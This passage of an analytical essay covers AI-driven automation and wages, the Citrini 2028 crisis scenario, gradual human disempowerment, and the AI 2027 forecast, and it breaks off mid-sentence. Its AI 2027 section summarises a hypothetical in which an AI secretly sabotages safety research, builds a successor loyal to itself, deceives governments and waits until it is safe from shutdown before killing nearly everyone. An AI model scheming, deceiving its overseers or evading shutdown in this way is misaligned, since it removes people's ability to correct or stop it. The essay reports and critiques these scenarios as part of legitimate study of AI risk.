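Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) reaches a similar result for the very long run. He expects wages to settle at the value of the computing power needed to do a person's work, while labour's share of income approaches zero. The bottom row of the table illustrates the difference between the wage and the share. Going from nine machines to 18 raises output from 10 to 19, so labour's share falls from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, but the wage stays at 1. Workers in such an economy become poorer relative to owners, though the amount they can buy does not necessarily fall.

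In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel are more concerned with inequality among owners. In today's economy, more capital tends to raise wages and lower the return on further investment, which limits how much richer wealthy savers can become than everyone else. Full automation would remove that limit. If two families began with equal fortunes and earned a steady 10 per cent, the one that reinvested everything would have almost four times as much after 28 years as the one that spent half its returns. Trammell and Patel propose heavy, internationally coordinated taxes on capital. Their conclusion assumes that rich families keep saving for generations, although heirs may spend the money, give it away or divide it among many children.

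Korinek has published opposite long-run results for wages, mostly because his models differ on whether machines can do physical work. In his model with Jones, published by an Anthropic institute, wages typically rise because AI automates only cognitive work and people still do the physical tasks. With Suh he also considered machines that can do everything, in which case wages fall. The slow progress in robotics that Lee expects would therefore protect wages as well as human survival.

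Korinek and Jones's model covers only the years to 2030. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. Compared with an economy without AI, GDP is 32 per cent higher, pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5 per cent lower, and pay in all other jobs is 34 per cent higher. Unemployment reaches nearly 12 per cent, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

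The labour share in that scenario falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Workers as a group would earn about 59 (45 per cent of 132), almost the same as the 60 they would have earned without AI. Owners' income would be about 80 per cent higher than without AI. Korinek and colleagues do not give a probability for this outcome.

### Citrini's crisis of 2028

Unemployment of 12 per cent alongside a booming economy may seem odd, because people without jobs usually spend less. Korinek and colleagues state that they left out this drop in spending. It is the main subject of Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an essay by James Van Geelen, founder of the investment-research firm, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. They wrote it as a memo from June 2028 and called it a scenario, not a prediction.

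In the scenario imagined by Citrini (2026), companies dismiss office workers because AI is cheaper, and profits rise at first. The savings pay for better AI, which allows more dismissals. People who have lost good jobs spend less or drive for Uber, which pushes down drivers' wages too. Companies that sell to consumers then lose revenue and cut costs by buying more AI. Software firms default on their loans, some of which life insurers have financed with customers' savings, and investors begin to doubt the $13 trillion of US home mortgages. By June 2028 in the scenario, unemployment is 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 is 38 per cent below its peak. The labour share has dropped from 56 to 46 per cent in four years, and federal revenue is 12 per cent below projections.

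The essay's own figures don't fully support at least one link in this chain. Citrini Research writes that a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment cuts consumers' discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent. It also attributes about 75 per cent of that spending to white-collar workers, so if 2 per cent of them stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only about 1.5 per cent. The rest of the fall would have to come from people who still have jobs but spend less out of fear, or from job losses concentrated among the highest earners. The essay describes both effects but gives no evidence for their size.

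### Where the lost wages go

Citrini popularised the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Machines spend nothing on consumer goods, as Citrini notes in support of the idea, but their owners receive the money that workers used to get. Citrini's essay gives the example of a company that cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Suppose its sales stay at $120 million, an invented figure.

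| Who receives the $120 million | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | $100 million | $70 million |
| AI suppliers | $5 million | $20 million |
| The company's owners, as profit | $15 million | $30 million |

The employees' $30 million has gone to the owners and the AI suppliers, so total income is the same, but total spending may fall. If the employees would have spent 90 per cent of that money and its new recipients spend half, consumption falls by $12 million.

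Investment can fill the gap. If the AI suppliers spend the $12 million on data centres, that money becomes income for builders, chipmakers and power companies. Lower prices can also help by leaving the company's customers with more money for other things. An economy could even keep growing with few ordinary consumers if its owners bought most of the output to build more machines.

Demand could collapse if owners want to save much more than anyone wants to invest, and interest rates can't fall far enough to close the gap. Companies would then have unsold goods, cut production and lay off more workers. Household debt would deepen the fall in demand. But GDP would fall too, so Ghost GDP could not last. Citrini's imagined economy does enter a recession in 2027, although its technology companies still spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, which would support demand.

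Governments could also give money to people who lost their wages. Citrini objects that tax revenue, which comes mainly from taxes on wages, would fall just when it was needed. But a government could tax the higher profits instead, and Citrini imagines proposals for a tax on AI computing and a public share in AI's returns. In its story, a slow and divided legislature is the obstacle, which is more believable than a shortage of income to tax.

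A model that leaves out profits can make a collapse in demand look inevitable. ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* describes a model that excludes companies' gains from AI to isolate the effect of lower pay. In the model's mildest scenario, GDP falls by about 1 per cent. That is a reasonable estimate of the effect of lower pay, but it can't show whether the economy as a whole would shrink.

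### What investors and economists made of it

Citrini published the essay on a Sunday, and share prices fell that week. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Brady (2026) reported that new US tariffs were also unsettling markets. The episode is evidence that investors were nervous about AI, but it is not evidence that the scenario is sound.

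The journalist Josh Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, replied that a crash caused by too much productivity growth "makes little sense". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities said the essay ignored basic macroeconomics. Flight argued that higher productivity lowers costs and raises real incomes, and that rapid automation would drive up the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks, which is the scarce-machine exception to the wage ceiling.

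These replies are convincing against the claim that the spiral has "no natural brake", but weaker against the possibility of a temporary slump. Higher productivity raises average income, but a dismissed manager may still be unable to pay the mortgage, and a banking crisis can begin long before average income catches up.

### What the data can show

Workers received 52.8 per cent of US income in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, while profit margins reached a record, according to Fortune (2026). Both dystopias predict a falling labour share, so the figure doesn't favour either one. It also doesn't show what caused the fall, and the economist Gregory Daco told Fortune that the productivity gains behind the record largely came before the AI boom. The figure isn't directly comparable with Citrini's fall from 56 to 46 per cent or Korinek's from 60 to 45,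 because their different starting points mean they must define the share differently.

Productivity growth is still ordinary, whereas Citrini imagined rates unseen since the 1950s. Fortune reports that output grew by 1.7 per cent while hours worked grew by 0.3 per cent, which implies that output per hour rose by about 1.4 per cent. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes one possible reason. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. This fits a model in which the tasks AI hasn't taken over limit total output.

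The clearest sign of displacement is among the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. A gap like this can show that employers are hiring fewer beginners for certain jobs, but not how many of the people who weren't hired found other work.

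Graduate unemployment is harder to interpret. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the rate for recent graduates at 5.8 per cent in early 2025, compared with about 4 per cent for all workers. But graduates had already lost their usual advantage over other workers before the pandemic, years before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

Employers attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, nearly double the total for all of 2025, according to the Partnership on AI. The figure relies on companies' own explanations, and some may be blaming AI for cuts they made because they hired too many people during the pandemic. It is also small compared with the roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals in a normal month in the United States.

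*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. That measure counts a firm that has replaced a department the same as one whose staff use a chatbot for emails. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) gives a better test of Citrini's spiral, which depends on AI raising profits. The share of companies reporting any effect from AI on their operating profit stayed at 37 per cent, although more large companies were using AI agents widely.

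Today's muted effects don't rule out a much worse outcome later. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, the paths to modest and extreme change differ little until after 2027.

Interest rates could eventually help distinguish between the two dystopias. Hanson expects them to be extremely high, because building machines would pay so well that everyone would want to borrow. Citrini imagines the yield on ten-year US government bonds falling from 4.3 to 3.2 per cent within four months as investors anticipate weaker spending. Inflation and central-bank policy also affect rates, so only a large and lasting change would be good evidence for either.

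## Gradual loss of human influence over an automated economy

People could keep their incomes in an automated economy and still lose their say over what it produces and how governments treat them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without a coup, a revolt or a sudden jump in AI ability, as ordinary business and government decisions replace people with machines one step at a time. They think the process could end in human extinction.

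### What institutions get from people

Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that none of these systems could run without people's work, taxes, service and attention. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI removed it, a government or a company could neglect people with few consequences for itself.

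People now do most of the economy's producing and buying. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of US GDP, and by the measure that Kulveit and colleagues use, workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Companies have reasons besides lower costs to replace workers with software. A person takes years to train, while software can be running on new machines almost immediately and is exempt from most of the minimum-wage laws, safety rules and payroll taxes that apply to employees. Students who expect a job to disappear may stop training for it, and the resulting shortage would give employers another reason to automate.

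Governments need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed governments to provide schools and extend political rights. They give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn them into democracies two generations later. A government that collected most of its revenue from AI companies and used machines as police would have less reason to make such concessions. Citizens might also be unable to challenge laws that AI had drafted and only AI could interpret.

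Cultural ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI can now also write and recommend content. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was slight and people did the posting, so the case shows only that a pattern of behaviour can spread partly through machines.

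Being needed has not always given people influence. Enslaved workers picked most of the cotton in the American South before the Civil War and had no political rights. Being needed gives influence to people who can withhold their work or their taxes, so Kulveit and colleagues' argument is most convincing for countries where people can already strike, resign and protest.

### How one loss speeds up another

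Governments regulate markets, and voters and newspapers restrain governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections, which can help a healthy institution correct a failing one, can also spread the failure. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence both smoking laws and attitudes to smoking. An AI company could similarly lobby for lighter regulation, earn more as a result, and spend part of the extra money on more lobbying.

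A remedy in one area can also weaken people's influence in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This protects living standards, but citizens now depend on the government for money, and it no longer depends on them for taxes. If the government also restricts AI-generated propaganda, it gains power over what people read.

People could gradually lose influence without any AI rebelling. A manager automates a department to keep up with a competitor, a minister automates an agency to keep up with another country, and a lonely person prefers an AI companion to no company at all. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes such outcomes as systemic risks, which can arise even if every AI system behaves well. Making each system do what its user wants would not prevent these outcomes and might even speed them up, because people delegate more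 to software they trust.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people buy 70 of every 100 units of output, and companies use the other 30 to build machines for one another. The table shows what happens if people's purchases grow by 5 per cent a year and the companies' part grows by 50 per cent, both invented rates.

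| Year | Bought by people | Used by companies | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 5 | 89 | 228 | 28% |
| 10 | 114 | 1,730 | 6% |

After ten years people consume 63 per cent more than at the start, so few might see a reason to complain. But companies that once made most of their sales to people could now do without those customers. Disempowerment becomes absolute if machines then outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can no longer afford necessities.

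### Companies without human customers

Other writers had described parts of this process earlier. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared from it, which he compared to a Disneyland with no children. The machines' wealth might at least benefit the machines themselves if they had experiences, but otherwise it would benefit nobody.

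In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander described how business decisions could gradually remove people from the economy. A company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor with a design program, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software. Each change raises profits. An automated investment fund then buys the company, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. In Alexander's simplest example, one company makes mining robots from steel and another uses the robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other and expand forever without a human customer.

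Alexander's own main objection was that companies start by selling to people, or to other companies that sell to people, so a closed loop would form only by accident. People would also be the final owners, even if they owned the companies through many layers of funds. He thought that small distortions might still add up over a long chain. If each of 100 companies passed on 99 per cent of what its owner or customer wanted, only about 37 per cent would be left at the end (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), unless somebody checked along the way. He didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI would arrive before such an economy had time to develop.

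Consulting by RPM's *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016) objected that the loop needs iron ore, so if people own the mines, robots can't multiply without their permission. This is a good answer to a loop that forms by accident. It is weaker if the mines belong to a fund whose software sells ore to the highest bidder, because then nobody decides whether to give permission.

### The production web

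Alexander explains why companies would automate but says little about what happens to those that refuse. Andrew Critch addressed this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which describes a "production web" of automated companies that supply one another.

In a hypothetical supply chain, a mine, a steelmaker and a robot manufacturer at first each have human managers who use software for advice. Then the robot manufacturer lets its software place orders directly. The steelmaker loses an order because its managers take two days to reply, while a rival's software replies in seconds. To win the order back, the steelmaker automates its sales, and soon the mine has to do the same. The companies then give their engineers and labourers generous retirement packages and replace them with software and robots.

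The three companies can now expand by trading with one another. Banks with human staff are too slow, so the companies pay each other in a digital currency, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Consumers enjoy cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies do any harm. Even the directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. People already depend on the companies for basic needs by the time they want to stop them, and the factories are too well defended. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, none of which the machines need.

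Critch's story ends the same way whether managers or engineers are replaced first. In another version, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports. Companies then move to countries with looser rules, which boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Critch compares this kind of process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one person wanders off. He therefore thinks that persuading or shutting down one company would not stop the process, and that governments would also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

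The story is weakest on why the companies stop benefiting their owners. A company that reinvested its whole surplus and grew by 50 per cent a year would still grow by 49.5 per cent if it gave 1 per cent of that surplus to people. After ten years it would be only about 3 per cent smaller than if it had given nothing. Competition alone is therefore a poor explanation for mass starvation.

In reply to similar criticism, Critch has argued that boards would tell their automated chief executives to stop consulting them because meetings slowed the company down, and that each board would wish its rivals had not done the same. Oversight could plausibly be lost this way, but directors who had stopped meeting could still collect dividends. For people to starve, the companies would also have to ignore their owners, and the courts and police would have to allow it.

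### Robots as legal persons

Owners could also lose their machines through legislation. In the robot-rights story that Critch and Tsimerman published in 2025, people grow fond of robots that listen patiently and keep secrets. Many robots argue for their own rights, partly because people trained or asked them to. Politicians come close to promising that they will do whatever their AI advisers recommend, and measurable parts of the economy improve. Some countries then give AI systems individual rights and let them stand for office, and some ban the ownership of very intelligent robots as a form of slavery.

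In the story, robots work for themselves from 2030. They promise to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to the people who created them. In countries with the ban, nobody can rely on income from owning robots. One loss leads to another: people's affection for robots leads to a change in the law, which changes who owns the robots, and farmland then goes to whoever can pay most for it.

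The early dates are hard to believe. Critch and Tsimerman imagine humanoid robots becoming common from 2027 and making up perhaps 2 per cent of the human-shaped figures in big cities. A city of eight million people would need about 160,000 of them, several times the number that all manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026. Even if the dates were later, the politics would be doubtful. Voters would have to share power with machines that factories can produce in unlimited numbers, even though a legislature could protect robots from cruelty without giving them votes or property.

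### The intelligence curse and oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine focus on the incentives of powerful people. They expect AI to automate organisations from the bottom up and eventually to surpass even the most talented people, which would end social mobility. Capital, resources and control over AI would then matter far more than human ability, and governments and companies would lose their incentive to care about ordinary people.

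The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to be governed worse or develop more slowly than their wealth would suggest. A government funded by oil can leave its citizens largely untaxed, which gives them less reason to take part in politics, and it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), oil is especially likely to have this effect because it brings in a lot of money, is the easiest industry to tax and is often state-owned.

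Research supports the resource curse only as a tendency. Carnegie Endowment's *Rethinking the Oil Curse* (2015) reports that countries with oil are twice as likely to have a civil war as those without, but that oil doesn't automatically bring the curse. This simple comparison can't show what causes the wars. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that the United States and Canada industrialised partly on resource revenues and stayed democratic, and that oil arguably financed decades of democracy in Venezuela. They suggest that the political curse may exist only in certain places or periods, such as after the oil-price rise of the 1970s. *It's the rents, stupid! The political economy of the resource curse* attributes the curse to patronage and competition for resource revenue, and argues that impartial institutions can reduce the damage.

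Norway is the best-known exception. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it now saves much of the revenue in a public fund. Its experience is encouraging for countries with good institutions because it shows that a democracy can survive sudden wealth. But most Norwegians still do work that others need and pay tax on their wages, so Norway doesn't show whether a democracy can survive when its people's work is no longer needed.

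Qatar and the United Arab Emirates come closer to such a test. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they have no vote and the government can deport them. The economy depends much less on citizens' labour, yet citizens receive generous benefits. The ruling families have shared money with them but not much power, which resembles relative disempowerment. The foreign workers are needed more but treated worse, which counts against any simple link between being needed and being treated well.

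The comparison with oil fails in several ways. Ross's *Politics of the resource curse* cites a definition of the rentier state, a state that lives on revenue such as oil money, with three conditions: foreigners pay the money, the government receives it directly, and few people are involved in producing it. AI profits clearly fit only the last condition. Many of the customers would be domestic, and private companies would receive the money first. These companies could also move their profits abroad, whereas an oil field cannot be moved.

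A more worrying difference is that oil can't do the work of a police officer or a tax inspector, so even the richest oil state needs people to run it. The comparison with oil states probably understates the danger from a fully automated state, but it overstates the danger in a country where AI companies are very profitable and most people still have useful work.

### Owners, voters and loyal AI

Legal ownership might be enough to keep people in charge. Econlib (2016), responding to Hanson's *The Age of Em*, argued that robots would "dominate" people no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterexample from the writer Beren Millidge, in which English landowners entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This is good evidence that owning assets that were valuable before a period of rapid growth doesn't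 secure influence during it. But the landowners didn't starve, and those who invested in railways and factories shared in the growth. People who own nothing would not have that protection.

Votes may protect people whose labour nobody needs. Rich democracies spend large sums on pensioners, few of whom still work, because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue, but expect them to matter less if politicians rely on AI to write and explain laws. A government that needed nobody's cooperation could also ignore an election more easily. But somebody would have to decide to do so, and that would look more like a coup by a few people than a gradual loss of influence by everyone.

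Another hope is that loyal AI would warn people before they gave up too much control, but a warning may not be enough when companies are competing. The steelmaker's AI could tell its directors that every company would be better off with human oversight, and the steelmaker would still lose orders if it alone slowed down to allow it. Loyal AI could help more by negotiating a limit that all the companies accepted. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and work as fast as the systems replacing those people. But a company's loyal AI might also advise it to lobby against any limit.

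Governments already restrict competition in many industries. If the law makes every airline rest its pilots, no airline loses business to its rivals by resting them. Critch himself notes that companies sometimes compete to be safer. Countries find it harder to agree to limit AI, because those that refuse could become the most powerful. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits to be mostly stopgaps. Their argument is more convincing for weapons and manufacturing than for courts, schools and elections, which a country could leave to people without losing many exports.

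### Taxes on AI use and companies run by AI

Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support people and pay for human participation in important sectors. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the overall loss of human influence.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. AI companies already bill by the token. With a 10 per cent tax, a company would pay the country where the customer used the service ten cents for each dollar of tokens sold. The cloud company that hosts the model would check the count. If it couldn't, the AI company would pay a standard amount based on average use, an idea taken from Norway.

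Irwin and colleagues prefer a tax on tokens to a tax on computing operations, because an improved model might write the same text with half the operations, which would halve the tax. But a model might also do the same job with half the tokens, which would halve a token tax too.

If AI were cheap, a token tax would raise much less than the taxes it had to replace. Suppose a clerk pays $12,000 a year in tax, and a company replaces the clerk with AI that costs $3,000 a year (both figures are invented). A 10 per cent tax would raise $300, and replacing the full $12,000 would take a rate of 400 per cent. Irwin and colleagues' version of the tax would raise nothing here, because it exempts business use to avoid discouraging investment. The government would have to tax the company's higher profits or its customers' spending instead.

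The exemption also leaves out companies that trade only with one another. Irwin and colleagues limit their proposal to a period when people are still the main consumers. They acknowledge that companies could hide AI use by running models on their own computers, and that the United States has threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. To counter such threats, they propose that a coalition of countries adopt the tax together.

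Any large tax on AI also gives the government an income that doesn't depend on workers, which is the condition behind the intelligence curse. Irwin and colleagues want legislatures to act while they still have an incentive to look after citizens. A legal right to a share of the money, like the yearly dividend Alaska pays residents from its oil fund, would help, but a later government could reduce or abolish it.

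Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a more limited kind of legal personhood than the one in Critch and Tsimerman's story. Their "A-corp" is a company run by AI systems but owned by identifiable people. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, but it would have no vote. Every action would need a digital certificate, and a register would record what each AI agent may do, such as spend up to $10,000. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to work through such companies. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some organisations that govern themselves through software.

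Registration would restore some of the records that regulators lose in Critch's production web, and a court could confiscate an A-corp's assets. But A-corps could also become very rich. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could tax them and redistribute the money, and that voters could ban AI from critical sectors. This assumes that voters will keep their power, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. A register would also show who owns a company, but not whether the owner understands what the company does.

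### Measuring dependence on people

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision and how much widely consumed culture it produces. In government, they suggest measuring the complexity of laws and AI's role in courts, policy and the security forces. Some of these measures are ambiguous, since laws were complicated before AI existed, and a board may accept every AI recommendation because the recommendations are good.

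Governments' and companies' dependence on people may be easier to measure than people's influence over them. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide about four-fifths of US federal revenue. If that share fell by half and taxes on AI companies made up the difference, the government would have much less financial reason to keep people employed and educated. Statisticians could also record what share of companies' sales ultimately goes to households. In the earlier table, that share falls from 70 to 6 per cent.

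Strikes and staff shortages provide another test, because they show how long a company can run without its workers. Workers at a power company still have bargaining power if it has to shut down within a day when they stay at home. They have lost most of that power once the company can run for months without them, even if it still pays them well.

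## AI 2027: a robot economy built in an arms race

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which all of humanity loses the bargaining power that comes from being needed. A misaligned AI system waits until machines can do all the work it depends on, then kills nearly everyone.

Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster. Scott Alexander, who also wrote *Ascended Economy?*, rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. They published the scenario on 3 April 2025 with two endings, "race" and "slowdown". At the time, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to overtake people at every mental task, though their median dates were somewhat later. In an August interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said the team tried to get the main points right and knew many of the specific details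 were unlikely.

### The race ending

AI 2027 begins with a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems mainly to automate AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50 per cent faster than they would with human researchers alone, and by January 2027 three times as fast. China then steals OpenBrain's best model, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, closes much of the gap. By the autumn of 2027 OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each working at 60 times human speed.

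OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging the research that might expose its real goals. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. A researcher leaks the warnings to the New York Times, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company. In October the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's.

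Robots become important in 2028. Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones, where the usual regulations are waived and production is planned by AI. People who have lost their jobs elsewhere move there for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs their work through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The zones produce some weapons and consumer goods, but mostly they build more manufacturing capacity. By the end of 2028 they make a million robots a month.

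In 2029 the American and Chinese systems propose a peace deal under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The two governments accept, unaware that it will serve the goals of the systems it replaces. By then most people live comfortably on a basic income. By early 2030 factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 starts to see people as an obstacle. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the few survivors.

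### Robots as replacement workers

Robots matter in AI 2027 mainly because they replace the people who run power stations, mines and chip factories. The story has plenty of weapons, but no robot army conquers anyone. In late 2027 Agent-5 could already attempt a coup, but it holds back because people could probably still switch it off. Lifland told AXRP that the AI systems are in no hurry and wait until they are almost certain to survive on their own. The Robots in *R.U.R.* revolted without making sure of this. Alexander writes more bluntly in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that misaligned systems would want their own industrial base so that they could kill everyone "without the lights going out".

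In this story, AI therefore has to be self-sufficient to kill everyone, but not to take control. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. At that point there are few robots, and the AI systems still depend on millions of workers. Politics protects Agent-5 in the meantime, because officials rely on its advice, fear China more than they fear the AI, and have no proof that it is deceiving them.

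Slow progress in robotics might not save anyone from an AI with hidden hostile goals, because the AI would lose little by waiting a few more years. But it would have to deceive people for longer, while they could still stop it by refusing to work. If Lee is right that the robots need decades, the scenario would need an explanation of how the AI went undetected for that long.

### The slowdown ending

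In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that the copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, brings in outside researchers and questions the copies separately. The copies contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement reasons in English, so people can read what it is planning. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President has the company take over most of the computing power of its five closest American competitors, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

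Kokotajlo and colleagues' slowdown scenario also includes a robot economy. The United States and China announce special economic zones in February 2028, and by May they have armed robots as well as factory robots. The robot army is more advanced than any human army but much smaller. The misaligned Chinese AI and the aligned American one bargain without the Chinese leaders' knowledge. People survive and poverty disappears.

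Power is still very concentrated, because a committee of 10 to 20 technology executives and government officials directs the AI. Around 2030, AI systems help protesters overthrow the Chinese government in a bloodless, drone-assisted coup, and most countries join a world government under American control. Both endings contain millions of robots, so whether people live depends on the goals of the systems that run the robots.

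The two endings' robot production figures are hard to reconcile. AI develops more slowly in the slowdown ending, yet production there is projected to reach a million robots a month by mid-2028, about six months earlier than in the race ending. The projection includes vehicles and assembly-line equipment, which may explain part of the difference.

### Car plants, bombers and robots

The production figures start from the American car industry, which makes about a million cars a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting a tenth of its factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. Assuming one robot per car is cautious in terms of materials, because a car weighs far more than a humanoid. It is much bolder to assume that output then grows to a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

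AI 2027 models the conversion on the Second World War. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Output rose sixteenfold in four years, doubling about once a year.

Many car makers contributed engines and parts. General Motors cleared five car plants in 1942 and refitted them to build naval aircraft designed by Grumman. The first fighter flew about eight months later, though producing large numbers took longer. Alexander's example is Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run in Michigan, which Ford built on farmland. The building and much of the equipment were new, but Ford moved its existing managers, engineers and suppliers to war work. The factory was finishing a bomber an hour three years after the government first asked for it.

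AI 2027 assumes that a million superintelligent systems could organise a conversion about five times as fast, which would have cut Willow Run's to about seven months. In the slowdown ending, the conversion takes only four or five months, from February to the middle of 2028. Alexander describes the claim as a conversion in one year instead of three, and says he is sceptical even of that.

Factories installed about 50,000 industrial robots a month in 2025, and manufacturers shipped about 4,000 humanoids a month in the first nine months of 2026. A million robots a month would be about 18 times the two combined. That increase would be close to the wartime rise in aircraft production, but it would take about two years instead of four. If only humanoids count, the increase would be more than 200-fold.

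Some differences favour robot production. A humanoid is much smaller than a bomber and has no crew who could die if it is faulty. Willow Run also struggled to find and keep workers, but a robot factory could use an AI system that sees what beginners are doing and trains them on the job.

Robots would be harder to mass-produce than aircraft for other reasons too. Ford and General Motors built aircraft that other companies had already designed and flown, while the factories in *AI 2027* build new designs. A car plant has welding and assembly lines but doesn't make small precision gears, touch sensors or robot hands, so the suppliers of those parts would have to expand too. The motors also need strong magnets, and China makes about nine-tenths of the world's best kind. An arms race with China could therefore cut off the American robot industry's supply of magnets as it tried to grow.

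Durability may be the biggest difference. A wartime bomber only had to last for a limited number of missions, and a ground crew repaired it after each one. Robots meant to replace every human worker have to run for years, with other robots repairing them. The wartime record is good evidence that a government can get enormous numbers of complicated machines built within a few years, but much weaker evidence that those machines could then operate without people.

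### How the forecasts have done

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first months with what had happened and estimated that progress on the measurable forecasts was roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

| Forecast | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
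| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 per cent depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combine the results. A simple average of the 15 forecasts gives 75 per cent, but seven of those are about computing power, so they preferred to average over categories. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of within 2027. They also expect the growth of computing power and research staff to slow, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

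Since then their forecasts have become shorter again. They track the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI system so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. A later update from AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put the pace of progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the prediction. The scenario came out a quarter of the way through 2025 and has automated coding arriving around the start of 2027, so at 75 per cent of the pace the date would be

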